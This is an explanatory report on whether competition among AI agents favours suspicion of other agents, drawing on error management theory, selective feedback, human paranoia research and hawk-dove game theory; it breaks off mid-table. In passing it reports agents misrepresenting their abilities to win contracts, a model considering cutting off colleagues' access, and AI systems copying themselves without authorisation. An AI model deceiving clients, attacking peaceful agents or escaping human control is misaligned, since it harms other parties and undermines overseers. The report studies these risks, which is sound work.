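# Selection for Hostile Threat Detection in Competing AI Agents

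## The question and its basic terms

AI agents are programs, most of them now built around large language models, that work on a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code, sending messages, buying and selling. They increasingly work on shared servers and in open markets, where they meet agents that act for other people and whose intentions they cannot verify. Developers and customers keep the agents that do well there and drop the ones that do badly. The question is whether this competition favours agents that assume another agent is hostile when its intentions are unclear.

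Suppose an agent is rewriting a company's web service in a new programming language. It returns to the shared server after an hour and finds the old version running again and its own files gone. Three different causes could leave this same evidence. A rival may have sabotaged the work. A faulty script may restore the old version every hour. Or a second agent, acting for someone else in the same company, may have orders to move the service to a different language. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that set up this third situation with Claude models.

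### Suspicion, caution and attack

An agent's counterpart is any other agent it meets, whether rival, partner or stranger. A counterpart is ambiguous when its observed behaviour fits both hostile and peaceful intentions. An agent facing an ambiguous counterpart can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is treating a peaceful counterpart as hostile, and a miss is treating a hostile one as peaceful.

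Two things can make an agent quick to raise the alarm. One is a low alarm threshold, which is the probability of hostility above which the agent responds as if to a threat. An agent with a 5% threshold backs up its files even when it thinks hostility is unlikely, and may be right to, since a backup takes little effort. The other is judgement bias, which means believing hostility is more probable than the evidence warrants. An agent's "belief" here is the probability that best fits what it states and does, and the term doesn't imply an inner life.

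An observer could easily confuse an agent that overestimates hostility with one that has a low threshold for responding. Suppose that one in ten of the agents that undo others' work on this server do so out of hostility, a share called the base rate of hostility. Agent A estimates the probability of hostility at 10% and has a threshold of 5%. Agent B, on the same evidence, estimates it at 60% and has a threshold of 50%. Both raise the alarm. An experimenter can tell them apart by comparing their estimates over many incidents with what turned out to be true, which would show that B overestimates hostility. The experimenter can also make false alarms so harmful that only an estimate above 55% justifies a response. If both agents adjust their thresholds, A stops raising the alarm and B continues.

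What an agent does after crossing its threshold is a separate question. An agent acts cautiously when it protects itself without harming anyone, for instance by making a backup, restricting access to its own files, or asking a human. It attacks when it damages the counterpart, for instance by killing its processes or locking its account. An agent may feel certain of hostility, in the sense just given, and only make backups. It may also attack a counterpart it considers innocent because that counterpart is in the way. One model in Anthropic's test, for example, considered cutting off the access of agents it called "real colleagues". An experiment can separate caution from attack only if it gives the agent a harmless way to take precautions. To find out whether suspicion causes an attack, the experimenter can give the agent proof that the counterpart is peaceful and see whether the attack stops.

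These distinctions matter because selection acts on results, which follow from actions. When A and B act the same way, they get the same results, so any selection process that keeps one will also keep the other. A finding that alarmed agents win would therefore not show whether biased agents win.

### What selection means for software

In this report, selection means any process that keeps, copies or reinforces some agents or behaviours over others according to their results. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, stated without reference to genes: individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Competition alone does not meet these conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of how systems of several agents can go wrong, points out that competitive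 pressure may exist even where no agent can adapt. AI agents can adapt in at least four ways.

| Form of selection | What varies | What carries over | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement in training | The behaviour a model tries out | The adjusted parameters of the model | A higher reward or a lower training error |
| Replacement by developers and customers | Models, versions, products | Designs, data and training environments that developers reuse | Sales, renewals, test scores |
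| Copying of successful prompts | The agent's standing instructions | The text, usually with changes | Whatever earns a prompt its copies, such as profit |
| Self-modification | The agent's own instructions, memory, code or policy | The rewritten version | The results by which the agent judges a change |

Hammond and colleagues identify gradient descent as the most prominent pressure on today's most powerful systems. This procedure adjusts a model's parameters step by step to improve its score on its training objective. They compare it to the growth of a single organism, and compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that decide which organisms survive. A reward for winning disputes could therefore lower one model's alarm threshold within a single training run, without a population of rivals or any customers.

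Prompt copying is the easiest route to observe in isolation, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) does this. Twenty agents, all running the same Claude model, answered one arithmetic problem a round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing text that tells a model what role to play. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) they wrote. New agents, given reworded copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt.

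Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors cost money. When tokens cost money instead, the agents ended up writing about half as much, and accuracy fell to 10%. Late prompts in that condition contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned these changes.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though selection did not act on it directly. This model gets sums wrong when it writes little, so selection for short answers also lowered accuracy. Suspicion might spread in the same way, without giving any advantage itself, if it is correlated with a trait that selection favors. The experiment does not test whether such a correlation exists, because its agents solved sums and never encountered each other.

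With self-modification, variation and inheritance both take place inside one agent. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on how they had done, and then rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. People may still have some control over such a process. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) distinguishes producing new programs from rewarding them. Existing programs determine what their successors look like, while humans, at least initially, decide which lineages receive computing resources.

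### The argument that competition breeds conflict

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection is likely to make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich (2025) reconstruct his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* and reject much of it. According to the argument, AI will meet Lewontin's conditions because there will be many systems, they will differ in how well they do, and developers will carry features of successful systems into later ones. The argument also holds that this kind of selection typically produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, among kin or where favours are returned, and Hendrycks thinks these are unlikely to hold for systems that surpass humans in every respect. Competing companies and states pick whichever agents work best, and he expects those agents to deceive, seek power and follow moral rules only loosely.

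*AI and Evolution*, a short version of the argument, gives a reason why decent buyers would not simply refuse such agents. People can measure whether an agent reached its goal but cannot see how, so they will copy the most effective agents, including any that used harmful means undetected.

Hendrycks's conclusion concerns selfishness, which is a different trait from suspicion. A selfish agent may trust a partner whenever doing so benefits it, and an agent devoted to its owner may suspect every other agent of hostility. Hammond and colleagues discuss traits closer to suspicion. They think it plausible that evolution gave humans conflict-prone dispositions such as vengefulness, aggression and spite towards out-groups, and that machine learning systems could acquire similar ones from training in competitive settings. They suggest this might happen where developers select systems by performance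 relative to other agents, or where several agents must compete for a limited resource.

Conflict caused by relative scoring would still not quite be a case of hostile threat detection. Relative scoring rewards an agent's rank or its lead over rivals, so the agent gains from any damage it does to them. This gives it a reason to attack even a counterpart it knows to be peaceful, without any false alarm. Hammond and colleagues also list whether relative scoring makes agents more conflict-prone than absolute scoring does as a largely unanswered question.

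They also describe a source of such dispositions that does not require competition. Models learn from human writing and may pick up human errors from it, such as the habit of treating every negotiation as a contest over a fixed pie. A model that is too quick to suspect others may have learned this from people, so its suspicion alone is not evidence that competition among agents caused it.

### The reply that people breed AI systems

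Boudry and Friederich do not dispute that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding satisfies them too. Breeders let meek and obedient dogs reproduce and often killed those that bit people, and many breeds became the opposite of selfish. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet that test because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw, and can weed out those that show signs of aggression.

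They argue that a competitive market need not change this. Flying became safer even though airlines compete hard, because regulators demanded safety and passengers rewarded it. Firms also borrow from each other's products and redesign their own in large leaps, which mixes lines of descent and somewhat weakens selection. An agent able to redesign itself would choose its changes with foresight, so self-modification would hardly be blind selection either.

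Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and an army may breed lethal AI. They would also share Hendrycks's alarm if AI systems ever "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control.

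The two camps differ mainly over how close the ecosystem is. Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it is further off than the trio suggest. The trio answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host machines. Rana and Singh object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators cannot use the distinction until there are measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable.

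The breeding analogy is a strong answer to Hendrycks on selfishness but a weaker one on suspicion, because a breeder may want suspicion. A company that buys an agent to guard its network or bargain with strangers could well prefer one that is quick to suspect, just as some people want a guard dog. The harm from a false alarm may also fall on the counterpart's owner, who has no say in which agent the buyer keeps. Boudry and Friederich themselves hold that in domesticated evolution everything depends on the breeders' desires. On that view, whether agents become suspicious depends on what buyers and developers reward, which remains an open question.

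Breeders also see only outward behaviour. Müller and colleagues argue that this limits how well tests can catch rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders worked for millennia without any knowledge of genetics, but grants that the practice carries risk. Boudry also objects that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone, and quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. This objection weakens the idea of a machine fighting for its own survival, but does little against the claim about suspicion. That claim requires only selection on a model's parameters or prompts, and a readiness to sound the alarm can be encoded in the parameters or in a few lines of a prompt.

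### Three conditions

Competition can favour suspicious agents only if there is heritable variation in suspicion, meaning that agents differ in how readily they treat an ambiguous counterpart as hostile and that the difference survives copying, training or rewriting. Neither condition is guaranteed. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model behave very much alike. In one trial, 18 of 30 chose the same name for their branch of a code project. If every agent in a population has the same alarm threshold, selection cannot act on it, and variation must come from different models, prompts or experience.

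Suspicion must also improve an agent's success on the measure that decides which agents stay. This means misses must lower its score more than false alarms do. If hostile counterparts are rare, or the measure counts only finished tasks, a suspicious agent may gain nothing, or may do worse because it turns partners away. Suspicion can affect success indirectly, as accuracy does in the token market.

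The final condition is that no stronger pressure opposes this selection. A developer may penalise unprovoked attacks, or customers may abandon an agent that quarrels with honest suppliers. The process that generates new variants can also be biased. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random as a control, accuracy drifted up from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs they could not rule out chance. If the drift was real, the charge on tokens was strong enough to reverse it. A language model that rewrites prompts might similarly tend to soften the suspicious ones, and selection for suspicion would then have to overcome that tendency.

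## When false alarms cost less than missed threats

Suspicion can improve an agent's results only if missed threats harm it more than false alarms do. Psychologists and evolutionary biologists have worked out in some detail what follows when one kind of error does more harm than another. They were studying animals and people, but most of their reasoning is arithmetic and also applies to software.

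### More errors at a lower cost

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, begin with a trade-off in any detector that works from uncertain evidence. Making one kind of error rarer makes the other more common. A smoke alarm that catches every fire will also go off when someone burns the toast, and manufacturers accept this because a missed fire is much worse. Haselton and Buss propose that natural selection shaped human judgement in the same way, favouring decision rules that leaned towards whichever error had repeatedly done human ancestors less harm, even if those rules made more errors overall.

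Haselton and Buss tested the idea on courtship. For most of human history, a woman who believed a false promise of commitment might have ended up raising a child alone, whereas doubting a sincere suitor would have led to little more than a delay. The researchers therefore expected women to underestimate men's commitment. In a survey of 217 undergraduates, women rated men as keener to avoid commitment than men rated other men, at 4.52 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale. Nobody measured what the men actually intended, so the conclusion that the women were the ones in error is an inference.

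Haselton and Buss also predicted that a bias should appear only where the costs of the two errors favor it. They argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest but should judge their own sisters' interest accurately, because overestimating it brings no benefit. By the same logic, an agent shaped by costly attacks from strangers should distrust strangers but not its owner's other tools. If it distrusted everyone equally, unequal costs alone would not explain the distrust.

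*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) collects studies from several fields that reached the same logic independently. It extends that logic to any decision under uncertainty where one error does more harm than another, whether an animal, an organisation or a machine makes the decision. In one of its cases, which is close to the question about AI agents, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock argued in 1998 that it is better for a state to overestimate its rivals' aggressive intentions and arm itself than to assume they are benign and invite attack. That holds only if arming is cheap and does not make the rivals more hostile.

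### The threshold

The rule takes three lines to derive. Let p be the probability that a counterpart is hostile, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each measured against what the right action would have cost. An agent that responds pays F if the counterpart turns out to be peaceful, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. An agent that does nothing pays M if the counterpart is hostile, so its expected cost is pM. Responding is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

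p > F/(F + M).

Suppose an agent finds its files missing from a shared server. It would lose 100 units by ignoring a real attack and 5 by responding to an imagined one, so it should respond when the probability of hostility exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%. Suppose also that 2% of the agents it meets are hostile, and that missing files are three times as likely if the counterpart is hostile as if it is peaceful. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hostility triple from 2 to 98 to 6 to 98, a probability of 5.8%. The agent should respond, although the counterpart is peaceful in about 94% of such incidents.

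Of 1,000 incidents of this kind, roughly 58 involve a hostile counterpart and 942 a peaceful one. An agent that always responds raises 942 false alarms and loses about 4,700 units, while one that never responds misses 58 threats and loses about 5,800. Always responding therefore loses less, even though it produces about sixteen times as many errors.

It does not come out very far ahead, and modest changes reverse the result:

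| Case | Probability of hostility | Alarm threshold | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 5, M = 100, base rate 2%, signal three times likelier from a hostile agent | 5.8% | 4.8% | Respond |
| False alarms cost twice as much (F = 10) | 5.8% | 9.1% | Ignore |
| Hostile agents are half as common (base rate 1%) | 2.9% | 4.8% | Ignore |
| The response averts less of the loss (M = 50) | 5.8% | 9.1% | Ignore |
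| F = 10, but the signal is ten times likelier from a hostile agent | 16.9% | 9.1% | Respond |

The biologist and psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this pattern, in which most alarms are false but still reasonable, the smoke detector principle. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) considers an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away burns 100 calories, and failing to run from a real lion does harm equal to losing 10,000. The animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. This is the same rule in other units. Fleeing burns 100 calories even when the lion is real, so a miss leaves the animal 9,900 calories worse off than fleeing would have, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is again 1%.

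Nesse adds that 99% of the animal's flights will be false alarms, but this is strictly true only of flights from noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also runs from a roar in the next bush, which is seldom a false alarm. Nesse's earlier and fuller paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), gives the figure for responses at the threshold, where 999 in 1,000 flights are false alarms if fleeing does a thousandth as much harm as an attack. The share across all of an agent's responses depends on how often it meets clear evidence and how often it meets faint evidence.

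The 2005 paper also points out that many defences only reduce a harm, and that an optimal system should count only the reduction. For an agent, M is therefore only the part of the damage a hostile rival could do that a response would prevent. An agent with no effective defence gains nothing from detecting threats early, however severe they are.

Even when a missed threat is worse than a false alarm, a suspicious rule is best only if the difference in harm outweighs the rarity of the threat. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) describes an animal in a place with nine sticks for every snake. If snakes are not very dangerous, the animal should jump only when what it sees is distinctly likelier to come from a snake than from a stick. This is a bias against seeing snakes. If missing a snake is fifty times worse than jumping needlessly, the animal should jump even when what it sees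 is five times likelier to come from a stick.

### Which response, and whose costs

An agent should set a separate threshold for each response to a possible threat. If it loses 1 unit by making a backup that would save 100 in an attack, it should make one whenever the probability of hostility exceeds 1%. With the backup in place, it might lose only 10 units if a rival attacked. If it would lose 5 units by killing an innocent rival's processes, then killing them makes sense only when the probability of hostility exceeds 5/(5 + 10), or 33%. In practice the agent would probably lose more than 5 units from a mistaken attack, since a wrongly accused partner may refuse all further dealings. An agent that can protect itself at little loss therefore needs much stronger evidence to attack than to take precautions.

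A loss affects selection only if it changes the score used to decide whether to keep or drop the agent. If the loss from a mistaken attack falls entirely on the counterpart's owner, the effective value of F may be close to zero. The threshold for attacking then also falls close to zero, and error management theory does not rule this out.

Selection may also make an agent better at detecting threats instead of more suspicious. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, one of the few models to treat the two together, derives the best combination of bias and discrimination, the ability to tell threats from harmless situations. The best degree of bias depends on the difference between the losses from false alarms and from misses, after allowing for how often each situation arises. Investment in discrimination depends on the sum of those losses. When both errors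 cause large losses, an agent gains more from reading the logs or asking the counterpart than from moving its threshold. Nesse notes that better evidence also cuts the share of false alarms without reducing safety.

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that a standard prediction about single decisions can reverse when decisions repeat. The prediction is that an animal should flee from weaker signs of danger where predators are more common. In their model, an animal loses one unit of energy at every step and gains two by foraging. It dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is near, and it must store ten units before it can breed. As the chance of a predator at each step rises from 5% to 20%, the animal does best to wait for a stronger warning before fleeing. This is because hiding only postpones the foraging, and the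 animal will face the same danger later with less energy.

The inequality still holds, but F and M now change with the base rate. Trimmer and colleagues found that the reversal occurs only if fleeing leaves the animal worse off afterward. The reversal is also weaker if the danger is likely to pass soon, because then waiting helps. When they added a constant risk of death from other causes, more predators first made the animal warier and then bolder. An agent with a deadline and a fixed computing budget is in a comparable position. On a server with a few saboteurs, it can stop and check every odd event, but on one full of saboteurs, doing so might keep it from ever finishing its task.

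### Biased action with accurate beliefs

All of these results can occur even when everyone's beliefs are accurate. McKay and Efferson (2010) illustrate this in *The Subtleties of Error Management* with the actor George Clooney. Suppose he will approach a woman in a bar if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested, because a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face. If he correctly believes that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. His beliefs are accurate, even though an onlooker might call him deluded.

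In McKay and Efferson's model, the minimum belief needed to act is 1/(1 + z), ignoring a term for random noise in decisions, where z is the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the other. With z = M/F, this is the threshold F/(F + M) again. They stress how quickly the threshold falls. It drops from 50% to 17% as misses go from equally costly to five times as costly as false alarms. A rise from twenty to a hundred times as costly lowers it only from 4.8% to 1%. An agent that raises many false alarms may be responding correctly to a fairly ordinary difference in costs.

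Part of the dispute is about what "belief" means. Haselton and Nettle say that by adopting a belief they mean "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". On that definition, an agent that makes a backup at 5.8% believes it is under attack. McKay and Efferson object that this merges belief with behaviour, and that a theory about behaviour alone adds little to the ordinary economics of expected costs. They remark that a body that coughs too often need not have misjudged anything, because an unnecessary cough does much less harm than a disease.

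Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, likewise separate biases in cognition from biases in outcomes, and find recent evolutionary explanations inadequate. But they hold that a cognitive bias can be optimal while an outcome bias is not, and they call for closer study of the constraints imposed by the mechanisms behind behaviour. McKay and Efferson also allow that a cognitive bias can be useful. Someone listening to an approaching object does best to estimate its arrival accurately and get ready early. If some constraint makes accurate estimates impossible, estimating too early is better than estimating too late.

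The difference starts to matter once an agent has more than one decision to make. One agent might estimate hostility accurately and respond when the probability is above 4.8%, while another inflates the odds of hostility twentyfold and responds only above 50%. They act alike on that decision, as agents A and B did in the earlier example, but in the case of the missing files, the accurate agent puts the probability of hostility at 5.8% and the biased one puts it at 55%. If both could also launch an attack that makes sense only above 33%, the biased agent would attack and the accurate one would not. The biased agent would also tell its owner that sabotage is more likely than not.

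The biased agent is also harder to correct. If false alarms become twice as harmful, the accurate agent needs only a new threshold, while a biased agent with a fixed threshold must revise its estimate of every ambiguous counterpart. Selection across many different decisions, or as the harm from each kind of error changes, should therefore tend to favour accurate beliefs combined with adjustable thresholds. This is a reason to expect competition to produce quick precautions more readily than false beliefs about other agents.

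### When belief itself might bend

Johnson and colleagues, including Haselton, reply that real organisms face the kind of constraint that McKay and Efferson require. An animal can rarely keep accurate track of both how likely its errors are and how much harm each would do, and combining the two takes effort. A biased belief might use fewer resources or work faster. It might also have evolved more easily from existing mechanisms. And because natural selection proceeds by small improvements, it can stop at a biased belief when a better design can be reached only through worse ones.

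In the simplest cases, there is no separate belief to distort. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* discusses what the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls detection systems, which tie one signal to one response. For example, a cockroach runs when it feels the gust of air from the head of a striking toad. It is unclear whether the cockroach overestimates the number of toads or merely has a low threshold for running, since its nervous system may hold no estimate apart from the reaction.

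A language-model agent may differ from the cockroach because it can, in principle, keep its estimate of the probability of attack separate from the costs of each error. Its operator can state those costs in one line of a prompt, ask for a probability in the next, and change the costs without changing the question. Training could still link the two, because a reward that depends only on actions is the same however the model arrives at them. If the score counts only lost files and unnecessary backups, a parameter change that inflates the estimated probability of attack will earn as much as one that lowers the threshold for making a backup. A small network that maps observations straight to actions may have no separate estimate at all.

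Copied prompts offer a similar shortcut. The instruction "assume that other agents are hostile" is shorter than a table of costs and works equally well while the costs stay the same. On this reasoning, distorted belief is most likely in an agent selected on one narrow kind of decision. It should be less likely if the agent uses the same estimate of hostility for many purposes, or if training also scores that estimate for accuracy. This conjecture comes from theory about animals and people and needs testing on AI systems.

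McKay and Efferson describe how such a test can go wrong. Wilke and Barrett had people predict hits and misses in sequences that were as random as coin tosses. Participants tended to bet that streaks would continue, and because both errors carried the same penalty, this looked like a pure bias in belief. But every way of guessing does equally well on a random sequence, so someone who knew the sequence was random could have bet on streaks and lost nothing. A good test of an AI agent must penalize the biased belief, for example by rewarding the agent for accurate estimates in a setting where hostility is rare and the truth is later revealed.

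### Selective feedback

An agent can also become too suspicious when false alarms and misses are equally harmful, because experience corrects its misses but not its false alarms. If it trusts a hostile counterpart, it will usually find out, but if it shuns or attacks a peaceful one, it may never learn of its mistake.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. They showed that any process that repeats successful actions, including individual learning and competitive selection, is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially new and risky ones. A developer who drops every cooperative agent after one bad week makes the same mistake as an agent that drops every partner after one bad deal.

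Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that a bias remains even if a bad impression only reduces the number of further trials, without ending contact completely. In the worked example, a learner tries something twice, with results that have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more, then averages all the results. The expected final estimate is −0.14 instead of zero, and 59% of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

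The bias arises even though the learner has averaged its results correctly, because later evidence dilutes good first impressions more than bad ones. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after ten more results, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. A learner that uses Bayes' rule and allows for the size of its sample is unbiased on average. Yet in Denrell's model, most such learners still end up too pessimistic, and a minority who are too optimistic by a wider margin balance them out.

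Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, calculated how many learners get caught in this trap. In their model, a fox digs into burrows that contain either a rabbit or a badger. A quarter of the burrows hold badgers in good country, and three quarters do in bad country. The fox initially considers the two kinds of country equally likely. It gains one unit from finding a rabbit and loses one from finding a badger. It learns only when it digs.

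Even with the best possible strategy, 11.1% of foxes in good country came to believe they were probably in bad country. Only 0.2% made the opposite mistake. An unlucky fox that meets two more badgers than rabbits gives up digging, and after that nothing can change its estimate. Competition would not remove this error, because any more optimistic rule would bring in less food on average.

These foxes are mistaken, but they have no judgement bias. After two more badgers than rabbits, the probability of bad country is 90% by Bayes' rule, and about nine in ten of the foxes that give up are in bad country. The rest drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. A cruder learner of the kind Denrell describes would be both mistaken and biased. An observer who finds an AI agent wrongly convinced that a partner is hostile therefore needs to know what evidence the agent had before calling it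 biased.

For AI agents, the effect depends heavily on the response they choose. If an agent makes a backup, its counterpart remains free to act, so the agent can keep observing it and revise its opinion. Locking the counterpart's account stops the agent from gathering that evidence, and may create misleading evidence if the counterpart fights back. The effect also requires agents to discover the threats they missed. If a saboteur's damage looks like it came from a faulty script, the saboteur will keep its good reputation, and then neither kind of error gets corrected.

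Unlike foxes, agents can share memories, so one agent's good experience might correct another's bad one. But sharing does not remove the problem if everyone acts on the shared record. Denrell cites work on the same pattern in online reviews. Customers avoid products with poor reviews, so those products get few new reviews, and bad ratings last longer than good ones. A shared blacklist of suspect agents would have the same weakness.

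There is good evidence of the effect in people. In *Why So Cynical?*, the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. Participants underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy. Some found out how a stranger behaved only when they chose to trust that stranger, as in ordinary life, while others found out every time. Those who always found out became less cynical than those who got feedback only after trusting or got none at all.

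Participants underestimated the strangers' trustworthiness even when they were paid for accurate estimates. Paying for accuracy removes the advantage of erring on the safe side, so the result looks more like a distorted belief than a low threshold, though it does not rule out an evolved bias. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, which summarises work by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, presents one-sided feedback as the more immediate cause of distrust and error management as a possible longer-run reason.

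### Human paranoia as a comparison

Nichola Raihani and Vaughan Bell argue in *An evolutionary perspective on paranoia* (2019) that paranoid thinking, which ranges from mild worry to delusion, may rest on mechanisms that evolved specifically to detect and avoid social threats. Such mechanisms would have been useful where rival groups coordinated against individuals, which would help explain why paranoid people so often fear conspiracies. An evolved defence would also fit with how common milder paranoia is. *Paranoia and conspiracy* cites an estimate that a third of people frequently have paranoid thoughts.

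Several findings fit this account. *Conspiracy mentality, subclinical paranoia, and political conservatism are associated with perceived status threat* reviews studies in which paranoia was higher among people who faced discrimination. In one of these studies, paranoia rose when people met someone of higher status or from an opposing political group. People who placed themselves at the very top or at the bottom of society reported more paranoia than those in the middle. These patterns are consistent with paranoia being a defence against rival groups, but they would also appear if people learned distrust from bad treatment or from having much to lose.

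Paranoid belief does not reliably lead to defensive action, let alone attack. In *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, Horita (2023) ran a game with 884 Americans. One player could split money evenly, at 50 cents each, or make the unkind choice of leaving the other only 10 cents. The unkind choice never earned that player more, and for half the players it cost 10 cents. The other player could accept the decision without seeing it or take a guaranteed 30 cents. More paranoid people expected more unkind choices, even when these were costly, but they were no more likely to take the guaranteed 30 cents. They were also no more likely to be unkind when they divided the money themselves.

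An earlier experiment, *Conjecturing Harmful Intent and Preemptive Strike in Paranoia*, let players pay to strike first. Paranoia was again associated with more negative expectations, but its link to striking was weak and not statistically significant. The best predictor of a strike was the belief that the other player wanted to come out ahead. Horita describes paranoia as a low default threshold for detecting threats, but participants differed in how many unkind choices they expected, which is closer to a judgement bias than to a low threshold.

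The comparison with humans is a limited guide to AI agents. The evolutionary account is a hypothesis even for humans, and it assumes that a missed threat does great harm, which may not be true for software. An operator can restore an agent from a saved copy, whereas a person killed by a rival group is gone, so M is much smaller for the agent.

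## Hawk-dove contests and repeated dealings

The base rate of hostility in a population depends on how its agents respond to threats, although a single agent can treat it as fixed when setting its alarm threshold. If most agents back down at the first sign of a threat, attacking becomes profitable and more agents will do it, whereas attackers lose if most agents fight back. Evolutionary game theory studies strategies whose success depends on what others do, and it can predict how many attackers selection will leave in a population.

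The central concept of evolutionary game theory is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once it has become common. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used this concept to explain why animals often hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs, and mule deer hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The paper argues that such restraint, which biologists usually explained by its benefit to the species, also benefits the individual.

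### The stable share of hawks

The hawk-dove game is the simplest model of such fights. Two agents want the same resource, such as free processor time on a server, which is worth V to whoever gets it. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses C. A dove claims the resource but withdraws as soon as the other agent attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured. When two doves meet, each gets V/2 on average.

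| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| A dove | 0 | V/2 |

If h is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk earns h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V on average, and a dove earns (1 − h)V/2. The difference is (V − hC)/2, so hawks do better than doves when h is below V/C and worse when it is above. If V is smaller than C, selection pushes the share of hawks towards V/C from either side.

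With V = 4 and C = 10, the population settles at 40% hawks. A dove then earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and a hawk earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2. Competition leaves every agent, including the hawks, worse off than in a population of only doves, where each would earn 2. That population is not stable, because a single hawk in it would earn 4.

The 40% need not be a fixed group of aggressive agents. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) conclude that when the two sides are evenly matched, the stable outcome is probably a mixture, in which either individuals differ from each other or each one varies its behaviour. A developer who sees only that agents fight in some encounters and yield in others cannot tell which kind of mixture it is.

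The harm done by injury, C, has a large effect on how often agents fight. If C falls from 10 to 5, the stable share of hawks rises to 80% and the average payoff drops to 0.4. If C falls below V, fighting is always the better choice and doves disappear. Injury does little harm to an agent that its operator can restore from a saved copy within seconds, so such agents may fight more.

### Suspicion leads to retreat

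Suppose an agent believes that its counterpart will play hawk with probability q. With the same numbers, it expects 4 − 7q from playing hawk and 2 − 2q from playing dove, so playing dove is better once q exceeds 0.4. The threshold formula for false alarms and misses gives the same figure if the agent responds to a threat by retreating. In a false alarm, the agent loses 2 by yielding to a dove it could have beaten. In a miss, it loses 3 by fighting a hawk. The threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4.

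In this game, suspicion makes an agent back off, and an agent attacks because it expects no resistance. An observer would therefore be wrong to read every attack as a sign of fear, since fear makes an agent less likely to attack.

Judgement bias does little harm when the population is at its stable mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves, because hawks and doves then both earn 1.2. An agent that thinks 60% are hawks will always yield, and one that mistakes everyone for a dove will always attack, but both still earn 1.2, so selection favours neither. Selection starts to remove agents that always yield only if they exceed 60% of the population, because hawks then earn more.

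An agent that could recognise individual hawks in advance would do much better. While such agents are rare, one of them can yield to the 40% of counterparts that are hawks and take the whole prize from the rest. It would average 2.4, twice what the others get. Selection in hawk-dove contests should therefore favour accurate detection far more strongly than general suspicion. The accurate detector would still be aggressive, since it plays hawk against every dove it identifies.

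All of this depends on retreat being safe. If an agent loses everything by backing down, or a rival can destroy it before it gets away, the game is different, and fear can make attack the best reply.

### Waiting for the first blow

Real animals have more than two strategies, and Maynard Smith and Price simulated five. In their contests, two animals took turns choosing a harmless tactic, a dangerous tactic or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 if seriously injured. It also lost a small number of points for scratches and gained up to 20 for finishing quickly. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. The averages below are for a newcomer in a population made up almost entirely of Hawks or of Retaliators.

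| Strategy | What it does | Among Hawks | Among Retaliators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Never uses dangerous tactics and flees from them | 19.5 | 29.0 |
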